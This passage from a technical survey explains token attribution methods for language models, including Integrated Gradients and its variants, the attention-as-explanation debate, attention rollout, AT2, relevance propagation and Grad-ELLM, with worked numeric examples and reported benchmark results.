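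Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced steps. If the slope is taken at the end of each step, each sentence in the twice-stated case scores 0.45 with ten steps and 0.495 with 100. The totals are 0.90 and 0.99 instead of 1, and researchers call this shortfall the completeness residual. With one step and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients equals input × gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, and they advise checking the residual and adding steps if it is larger. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a neural translation system, where the method linked the German "morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, they found that the name "charles" wrongly pushed the model towards predicting a yes-or-no answer.

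### The argument from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms because they could not design a test that separated errors in the attribution from other explanations. If removing the top-scoring inputs has little effect, the attribution may be wrong or the model may be behaving oddly. A large effect may only reflect the unnatural input that the removal creates.

They start from sensitivity, the axiom that if the input and the baseline differ in only one place and the outputs differ, that place must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this, as the ReLU example shows. But the axiom applies only when there is a single difference. When a fact appears twice, the input differs from the baseline in two places, so leave-one-out satisfies the axiom even though it gives both occurrences a score of zero.

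Completeness rules out those zeros, since the scores have to add up to 1. It is also useful when people need the numbers themselves and not just a ranking, for example in a model that sets insurance premiums. But completeness alone guarantees very little, because a method that assigned the entire change to the first token of every prompt would satisfy it.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Training could have produced either network, so a difference in scores would be an accident of training. Gradients have this property, and Integrated Gradients inherits it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as another method that satisfies it, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as methods that do not. Those two pass scores back through the layers by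 special rules. Failing the requirement isn't necessarily a flaw, because someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may want scores that differ between two networks that work differently inside.

The null-player condition and linearity carry over from Shapley values, and few people object to them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a voting ensemble of models as an example of where linearity is useful.

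Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from research on cost sharing showing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the null-player condition, linearity and completeness together. A path method adds up slopes along a route from baseline to input, which need not be straight. To choose among the routes, they also require symmetry, which means that two input variables must get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

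This last step has two weaknesses. First, averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy all the axioms, and their results can differ sharply from those of Integrated Gradients. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because changing either input alone leaves f at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. Second, the symmetry axiom hardly ever applies to text, because word order matters to a language model and swapping two tokens nearly always changes its output.

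Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, input × gradient beat Integrated Gradients in seven of the twelve combinations, lost in three and tied in two. On LLaMA-3.2 3B with English passages, input × gradient scored 1.12 and Integrated Gradients 0.69, where higher is better. They used only 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, the bottom of the recommended range, so more steps might have narrowed the gap.

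### Choosing a baseline

Every score from Integrated Gradients is relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for images and recommend an all-zero embedding for text. They acknowledge that no token has this embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance.

They also advise choosing a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. This works for probabilities but not for log-probabilities, where zero means certainty. If "noir" has a log-probability of −0.2 on the real prompt and −9 at the baseline, the tokens' scores add up to 8.8. With a baseline that gives −2, they add up to 1.8, and the tokens may rank differently.

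In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects to using an all-zero embedding as the baseline because it could lie close to a word with a definite meaning. The usual baseline in the models he studied was the padding token, which fills up short inputs and is not itself trained. He recommends the mask token instead, because the model is trained to treat it as a stand-in for any word. In one test, he masked the top-scoring 20 per cent of words in film reviews and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted sentiment fell. For DistilBERT, a small language model, it fell by 1.96 with scores from the mask baseline and by 0.95 with scores from the padding baseline.

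Part of that gain may come from the test, which seems to have changed along with the baseline. Input × gradient has no adjustable baseline, yet its results also differ between the two sets of experiments (0.29 versus 0.65 in one case). GPT-2 and most other models that generate text also have no mask token to use as a baseline.

### Changing the path

Halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "black" lies a point that belongs to no word. The model never met such points in training, and its slopes there may have little to do with how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, reply with a path that stays closer to real words:

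1. Start at the embedding of the real word and list its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose a neighbour that lies roughly in the direction of the baseline.
3. Adjust its embedding so that every number lies between the word's value and the baseline's value. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the chosen neighbour until the path reaches the baseline.

Completeness still holds, as it does for every path method. Sanyal and Ren tested three sentiment classifiers on three sets of film reviews. The better of their two versions beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in eight of the nine combinations, judged by the fall in log-probability after removing the top 20 per cent of words.

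Staying near real words may not explain the improvement. On one dataset, choosing words at random from the whole vocabulary worked almost as well as choosing from the neighbours, with a fall of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best version and 0.45 for the straight path. When Enguehard later repeated the comparison with the mask marker as the baseline, the straight path did better in all nine combinations, so the baseline seems to have mattered more than the path. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) refines the idea of staying near real words by first placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for the nearest word to each.

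Enguehard also objects that the straight path changes all the words at once, so the intermediate points may represent a sentence with a different meaning. His method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask marker to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on the same measure in eight of the nine combinations.

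This method amounts to leave-one-out. By completeness, the slopes along one word's path add up to the target on the full sentence minus the target with that word masked. Running the model twice gives this difference exactly, without gradients. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When a fact appears twice, x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ moves, so the slope 1 − x₂ is 0 throughout, and both sentences score 0 again. The good results therefore show that masking one word at a time works well on film reviews, at least in a test that also masks words.

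### When completeness fails: mixture-of-experts models

The proof of completeness assumes that the target changes continuously along the path. Mixture-of-experts models break this assumption. Each of their expert layers replaces one large block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch a token to a different expert, which makes the output jump.

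For example, let f(x) = x for x below 0.5 and f(x) = x + 1 for x from 0.5 upwards. The output rises by 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1. This score misses half of the change, and adding more steps will not recover it.

Nguyen measured this in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, on 60 factual questions. The target was the logit of each token in the model's answer, and the baseline was all zeros. In one condition, the router chose experts again at every step of the path. In the other, Nguyen kept the experts the router had chosen for the real input and let only their weights vary. The table gives the median completeness residual as a share of the change in the target.

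| Steps | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

A residual above 100 per cent means the error is larger than the change the scores are supposed to explain. Adding steps did not reliably lower the residual when routing was recomputed. Freezing the routing lowered it for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200 steps. Nguyen's code reproduced the exact answer on a linear model, which makes a programming error unlikely. Smaller trials on Mixtral-8x7B and a Qwen model showed broadly the same pattern.

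Switching between experts is evidently the main cause, but it may not be the only one, because 17 per cent was still unexplained with routing frozen. Freezing also changes what the scores describe. In the one-number example, freezing the choice made at x = 1 turns the function into x + 1 everywhere. The score of 1 then matches the change exactly, but only because the frozen function rises by 1 where the real one rises by 2. With routing frozen, tokens also get no credit for influencing which experts the model used. If the scores need to add up, the residual is worth checking on every mixture-of-experts model, though a large residual does not by itself make the ranking useless.

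### HETA: adding curvature

A gradient treats the target as a straight slope around the input. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add information about how the slope itself changes. Their score for token i is

score(i) = M(i) × [0.5 S(i) + 0.5 I(i)].

M(i) is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the position of the prediction. S(i) measures curvature using the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. I(i) measures how much masking the token shifts the whole predicted distribution. None of the three can be negative, so HETA, like the norm, does not give the sign of a token's influence.

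In the example of the twice-stated fact, whether the two copies get credit depends on the definition of S. The slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which changes with x₂ but not with x₁, so the second derivative for x₁ alone is 0 and the mixed one for x₁ and x₂ is −1. The formula in the paper's main text uses only a token's own second derivatives, which makes S zero. Masking one copy has no effect either, so HETA gives both copies a score of 0. The paper's appendix defines S as the sum of the absolute values in the token's whole row of the Hessian. That makes S equal to 1, and both copies get credit.

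Curvature also doesn't help in flat regions. Pramanik and colleagues motivate their method with the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), whose slopes at (0, 0) are zero although a larger step would raise the output. But the second derivatives there are zero too. Pramanik and colleagues also count it as a failure that Integrated Gradients gives only zeros on the path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0). Zeros are correct here because the output is 0 at both ends, which leaves no change to divide between the inputs.

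HETA scored higher than every other method tested in the paper's experiments, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the measure. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on the Soft-NC measure and the runner-up scored 2.05. In a standard deletion test on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. Another measure subtracts the share of attribution on irrelevant text from the share on the evidence. By definition it cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for HETA, so those results are hard to interpret.

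Pramanik and colleagues also removed each part of the formula in turn and compared the top-ranked tokens with those that two OpenAI models had marked as necessary for the answer. Agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72 without curvature, to 0.69 without the masking term and to 0.64 without the attention term. Curvature seems to help, but it contributed the least of the three.

### Time and memory

Computing one gradient takes little time. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. The backward pass was so short because they did not compute gradients for the model's parameters, which are needed only for training.

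Each target needs its own backward pass, so the total depends on the number of targets. The table gives the number of forward runs and backward passes for a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, with 50 steps for the path methods.

| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes for the whole answer | Backward passes for each answer token separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
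| Input × gradient | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

Gradients for a single target take far less computation than removing tokens one by one (leave-one-out). Integrated Gradients can take more computation than leave-one-out when every word of a long answer needs its own set of scores. Sequential Integrated Gradients is slow even on short texts. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 film reviews with BERT on one graphics card.

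Memory is often the tighter limit. In an ordinary run, the software can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs them again, so the software has to keep them in memory or recompute them. In a 32-layer model, storing one list of 4,096 numbers per token at each layer takes about 0.26 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt, and a real layer produces many such lists.

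HETA needs even more memory. Pramanik and colleagues report a peak of 53.2 gigabytes for GPT-J on batches of eight 1,024-token inputs, which approximations cut to 31.7 gigabytes with a small loss of quality. They also report a time of 455 seconds for 1,000 inputs, which is hard to believe. The method masks every token in turn, so it needs about a million runs, which would take their graphics card hours even at top speed.

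All gradient methods also require access to the model's weights. Without it, an analyst has to fall back on removing tokens.

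## Following information through attention and layers

The third way of measuring influence starts from numbers the model already computes, whereas removal tests and gradients require extra computation for each response they explain. Attention is the only part of a language model that moves information between positions. A prompt token can therefore affect the next word only if attention carries its information, directly or in several steps, to the position where the model predicts that word.

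### What an attention weight is

In each layer, an attention head turns the list of numbers at every position into three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position i up to and including that one, and softmax turns the results into attention weights:

λ(i) = softmax( q · k(i) / √d ),

where d is the length of the lists. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ λ(i) v(i), which the model then uses to update the list at the current position.

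Attention weights resemble attribution scores because each token gets one, none is negative, and they add up to 1. But if a head gives "black" a weight of 0.7 when the model is about to write "noir", "black" does not necessarily account for 70 per cent of the decision.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against this reading. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both premises mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older type of model that reads words in order.

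To test the first premise, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention's τ was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.14 or less with both. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention.

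To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such alternatives for many texts, though not for patients the model had classified as diabetic, where a few telling words seem to determine the prediction.

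In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of documents kept their class both when the top-weighted sentence's weight was set to zero and when a random sentence's was.

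They then removed inputs in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, gradients needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

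Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence for poor agreement with other measures and attacked the second premise. They had two objections. First, a trained network calculates its weights from the text, so swapping in weights that it would never produce says little about the network. Second, the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false, because attention may offer one explanation among several. They backed this up with four tests:

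- **Uniform weights.** They trained models that had to give every word equal weight. On two news datasets this hardly affected accuracy, so attention there had little to explain. On diabetes records, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the same model eight times from different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes very different alternative weights less surprising.
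- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, although the weights could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace altered each text separately.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, to find out whether they point to useful words.

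The last test produced these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word such as "insulin" would help almost any classifier find diabetic patients, so the test does not show that the original network relied on it for a particular patient. The diabetes comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that adversary's F1 score had already fallen to 0.690.

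Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply weakens the argument from alternative weights, but it does not refute the finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures. That agreement is also an imperfect test. Leave-one-out can miss a fact's influence when the input repeats it, and Jain and Wallace say they do not regard either of the measures they compared with attention as the truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that, where their adversarial models succeeded, researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the only faithful account of a prediction. Attention therefore seems to be noisy evidence of what a model used.

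*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, mentions a study that suggests a possible compromise. The study found attention reliable for tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, but not for tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's results do not fit this finding well, since their question-answering tasks had some of the lowest correlations between attention and gradients, from 0.17 to 0.30.

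### Mixed values and attention sinks

The 2019 experiments suggest that mixing information between words is a large part of why attention weights and gradients disagree. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation between the two on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. An attention weight applies to a position, but after mixing, the list of numbers at that position also contains information from other words. Modern language models mix information in every layer, often dozens of times.

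In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with each word's effect on the output of a small six-layer transformer. The model had to decide whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured each word's effect by replacing it with an "unknown" marker. The correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, around zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last.

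A second problem is that raw attention ignores the values. A head multiplies each token's value by its weight, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. Language models often put this weight on the first token, called an attention sink, whose value tends to be small. Suppose, with one-number values for simplicity, that the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while "black" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The sink contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "black" contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Raw attention ranks the sink first, although "black" contributes five times as much. One remedy is to account for the size of the values, one of several proposed improvements to raw attention listed in *Order in the Court* (2021).

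### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout deals with the mixing by following the weights back to the input. First it averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one table, W. Each layer adds the output of attention to the list already at a position, so part of the information stays where it is. Rollout assumes that this part is half:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I,

where I is the table that leaves every position unchanged. Multiplying the tables for all layers then gives the share of each input token in each final position.

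Take a two-layer model and the three-token prompt "black dog :". In the second layer, the colon, where the model makes its prediction, attends mostly to "dog". But in the first layer, "dog" attended mostly to "black".

| | "black" | "dog" | ":" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention from "dog" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Layer 1, attention from ":" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, attention from ":" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
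| Rollout for ":" | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

After averaging with I, the layer-2 weights from the colon are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55. The layer-1 weights are 0.4 and 0.6 from "dog", and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 from the colon. "black" can see only itself, so its weight is 1. Three routes lead from the colon back to "black":

0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.24.

In the raw attention weights of the last layer, "dog" has eight times the weight of "black". Rollout gives them almost equal scores, because much of the information that reached the colon from the position of "dog" had originally come from "black".

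A variant, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from one end to the other. The smallest weight on a route limits how much it can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the route's weights together. The scores in the example become 0.5 for "black", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for the colon. Flow takes far more computation than rollout on long texts, because its work grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens and rollout's grows only with the square.

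In the verb experiment, raw attention in the final layer had a correlation of 0.29 with the effects of replacing words, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow did not show the same gain in a DistilBERT model trained to judge film reviews, where none of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention.

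Both experiments used models in which every word can attend to every other. In a model that generates text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both methods towards the start of the input. For example, if three tokens always spread their attention evenly over everything they can see, rollout for the third token gives the first token 32 per cent and the second 24 per cent after two layers. After 32 layers, the first token has more than 99.9 per cent, because it attends only to itself and so keeps any share that reaches it. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can see before applying either method to such a model.

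Rollout also does not target a particular output word, so it gives the same scores whether we ask why the model wrote "noir" or why it did not write "blanc".

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Averaging the heads, as rollout does, treats them all as equally informative. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model states the length of an American footballer's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three field-goal distances in the match report, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns one coefficient θ for each head and scores a source s as

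score(s) = Σ θ(h) × a(h, s).

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. Here a(h, s) is head h's total attention to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the output being explained. Suppose one head gives "black" 0.6 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. In a plain average, "dog" scores higher, at 0.40 to 0.35. If the first head has a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.1, "black" scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.16.

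AT2 learns the coefficients from removal tests, much as ContextCite learns its weights, but it does so once for each model instead of once for each response:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses. Treat each prompt token as a source and each sentence of a response as a possible target.
2. For each example, make 32 ablations by coin flip. Mask the attention to the removed tokens and record the log-odds of the original sentence.
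3. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
4. Start with equal coefficients and adjust them to raise the correlation between predicted and actual log-odds, averaged over the examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 steps with 512 examples in each.
5. To explain a new response, take its attention weights and apply the formula. No further ablations are necessary.

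Training AT2 takes about 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite with 32 ablations would need the same number to explain 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves runs when there are more than 2,000 responses to explain. Training optimizes only for correlation, so the size of the scores has no fixed meaning. A score of 2 does not mean that removing the token would lower the log-probability by 2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks, with 400 examples from each dataset. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles or answered questions from documents. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B reasoned before answering, and the sources included its own reasoning. The researchers measured how much the log-probability fell when they removed the five top-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations.

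AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradient norms. It performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each response with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. The comparison with gradients favours AT2 somewhat, since AT2 trains on ablations and both evaluation measures rely on them. The comparison with the surrogates is fairer, because they are also fitted to ablations.

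AT2 is also fast. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass. That time includes recomputing the attention weights, which many efficient implementations do not store.

AT2's main weakness comes from relying on attention. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to tokens that support either word, and AT2 cannot tell which tokens support which word. Like other linear surrogates, AT2 also misses interactions between tokens.

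### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation does start from a chosen output. It takes the logit of one token as the total relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, describe the principle that governs each step, conservation:

Σ R(i) in one layer = Σ R(j) in the layer above.

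Suppose the logit of "noir" is 4, with 3 coming from unit A and 1 from unit B. If A received 2 from "black" and 1 from "dog", its relevance of 3 splits in the same proportion, 2 and 1. If B received equal amounts from both, its relevance of 1 splits into 0.5 and 0.5. In total, "black" gets 2.5 and "dog" gets 1.5, which add up to the original logit of 4.

Different ways of splitting the relevance can satisfy conservation. Suppose A had received 5 from "black" and −2 from "dog". Splitting in proportion gives 5 and −2. Another common rule ignores negative contributions and gives 3 and 0. Both conserve the total of 3, but only the first shows that "dog" counted against the output. Splitting in proportion becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a unit with relevance 1 would pass on 50 and −49. To prevent this, software usually adds a small constant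 to the divisor, which means relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

Attention adds a further choice about how to divide relevance, because a head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.4 times a value of 5 contributes 2, one option is to treat the weight as fixed and give all the relevance to the value. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half to each, which is reasonable but not required by the arithmetic. The weight's half continues back through softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content.

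Normalisation layers, which rescale the list of numbers at each position to a standard size, need their own rule because doubling every number leaves the layer's output unchanged, so input × gradient scores taken across the layer add up to zero. AttnLRP treats the layer's divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. This preserves the total but ignores any influence a token has by changing the divisor.

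*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* computes relevance for each attention head, combines it with gradients, drops the negative values and joins the results across layers. This gives a separate relevance map for each class.

Huang and colleagues used AttnLRP on prompts that ask a language model to write optimisation algorithms. The example code in the prompt and the accompanying strategy instructions had the most influence on the code the model wrote. Huang and colleagues then supplied established algorithms as examples, and this approach had the best average rank in five of six comparisons with other methods. This result fits the attributions but does not confirm them, since good examples might have helped whatever the scores had been.

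### Grad-ELLM: attention combined with gradients

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, combine attention with gradients for models that generate text. For one head, the score of token i is

H(i) = ReLU( λ(i) × [ w · v(i) ] ),

where w is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the output of attention. The weight λ(i) measures how much the head takes from position i, v(i) is what it takes, and w measures how much that raises the logit. In the sink example, suppose that raising the head's output by 1 raises the logit of "noir" by 3. Then "black" scores 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2 and the sink only 0.24. If the same change lowers the logit of "blanc", ReLU sets both tokens' scores for that word to zero, so the scores depend on the target.

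The method then adds up the scores from several layers. It also replaces the softmax weights with the raw query–key similarities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, softmax turns similarities of 5, 4 and 1 into weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while rescaling turns them into 1, 0.75 and 0. Huang and Chan call this loosening and use it to highlight tokens that resemble the most attended one.

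The derivation simplifies the model by treating the logit as a sum of the attention outputs of all layers, which leaves out the feed-forward blocks that process each position between attention steps. It also credits the value at position i to token i, even in high layers, where that value contains information from many tokens.

Huang and Chan tested the method on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. Two of their measures blank out tokens at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and keep the same share of the text for every method. One mostly keeps high-scoring tokens and the other mostly removes them. A third measure, deletion, removes tokens from the top of the ranking and records how often the predicted class changes. Higher values are better on all three measures.

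| Measure | Model | Grad-ELLM | Raw attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping high scorers | Llama 8B | 0.401 | 0.278 | 0.379 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.383 | 0.307 | 0.333 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.593 | 0.619 | 0.510 |
| Removing high scorers | Llama 8B | 1.115 | 0.430 | 1.078 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.491 | 0.354 | 0.548 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.420 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Deletion | Llama 8B | 0.269 | 0.276 | 0.231 |
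| | Mistral 7B | 0.271 | 0.302 | 0.238 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average on both random-blanking measures for Llama 8B and on the first measure for Mistral. But random scores came second on both measures for Llama 8B, ahead of Integrated Gradients and every other established method, and first on the second measure for Mistral. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on the text more evenly. A simpler explanation is that these measures favor widely spread scores, such as random scores and Grad-ELLM's. Huang and Chan dispute this for their measures in general because they say random scores perform poorly, but the averages for the two smaller models don't support that claim.

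On deletion, which depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, raw attention from the last layer did slightly better than Grad-ELLM on both models. Loosening seems to be part of the reason, because without it Grad-ELLM's score on Llama 8B rose from 0.269 to 0.284, above raw attention. Huang and Chan acknowledge that dense scores put Grad-ELLM at a disadvantage on deletion, because small amounts of noise can change the ranking.

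Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage is speed. On film reviews with Llama 8B, it took 0.32 seconds per text, about the same as using raw attention. Input × gradient took 0.63 seconds, Integrated Gradients took 6.45, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, took 45.2.

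## Attribution to one chosen output

Attention rollout gives the same scores whichever word the model writes. Removal tests, gradients and relevance propagation start from a target instead, and the choice of target decides what the scores mean. In output-specific attribution, the target f takes one of three forms:

- the logit, log-probability or probability of one token at one step
- the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens at the same step
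- the total log-probability of a span, meaning several tokens in a row.

An input token's score is then its influence on f, measured by any of the methods described so far.

### The Attribution Contract

The meaning of a score depends on more than the target. Nguyen lists five things an analyst has to state and calls the list an Attribution Contract. The table shows this contract for the question of which prompt word "noir" came from.

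| Element | Choice for "noir" |
|---|---|
| Score being explained | Log-probability |
| What is held fixed | "Le chien est", already written |
| Output | The token "noir" at the fourth step |
| Generation process | One token at a time, left to right |
| Tokens eligible for credit | The prompt tokens |

Text held fixed stays in the model's input, but the attribution method does not remove or vary it. With some methods, holding text fixed does not affect the other tokens' scores. Leave-one-out, for example, removes only "black" when scoring it, so "black" gets the same score whether or not "Le chien est" is also eligible. Integrated Gradients moves all the eligible tokens away from the baseline together, so including "Le chien est" changes the slopes along the path and therefore the score of "black".

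The generation process matters for attribution because some language models do not write from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we can attribute "Paris" to words in the prompt or to the round that determined it. Removing tokens cannot identify the round.

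The contract also explains why two sound methods can disagree. For example, the variants of Jacobian Scopes use the same calculation but explain different scores, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. The five elements don't include the attribution method or its baseline. Both can change the ranking, so anyone reporting scores should state them too.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

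All three numbers describe the same output token, and a higher probability always goes with a higher log-probability. It is tempting to treat the choice as a detail, but their gradients differ. The log-probability of token w is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

log p(w) = z(w) − log Σ exp(z(v)).

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to an input token's embedding. Differentiating the logarithm divides each exp(z(v)) ∇z(v) by the sum of all the exponentials, and exp(z(v)) divided by that sum is p(v). The chain rule then gives the gradient of the probability:

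∇ log p(w) = ∇z(w) − Σ p(v) ∇z(v)

∇p(w) = p(w) × ∇ log p(w).

The log-probability's gradient is therefore the chosen logit's gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. In the toy vocabulary, "noir", "blanc" and "brun" have probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Each input token's embedding in this example is the single number 1, so its slope equals its input × gradient score. The slopes of the logits are invented.

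| Input token | Logit of "noir" | Logit of "blanc" | Logit of "brun" | Log-probability of "noir" | Probability of "noir" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "black" | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| "dog" | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

"French" scores highest when the target is the logit of "noir", but zero when the target is the log-probability, because it raises all three logits equally and so leaves the probability of "noir" unchanged. The token "dog" scores zero for the logit and 0.23 for the log-probability, because it lowers the logit of a competing token.

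Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn the case of "French" into a general objection. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. Two networks that always make the same predictions can therefore have completely different logit attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret, who worked with image classifiers, conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own. That is a little too strong, since the gradient does describe how that logit responds to the input in a particular trained network, even though it doesn't show how the network's probabilities respond.

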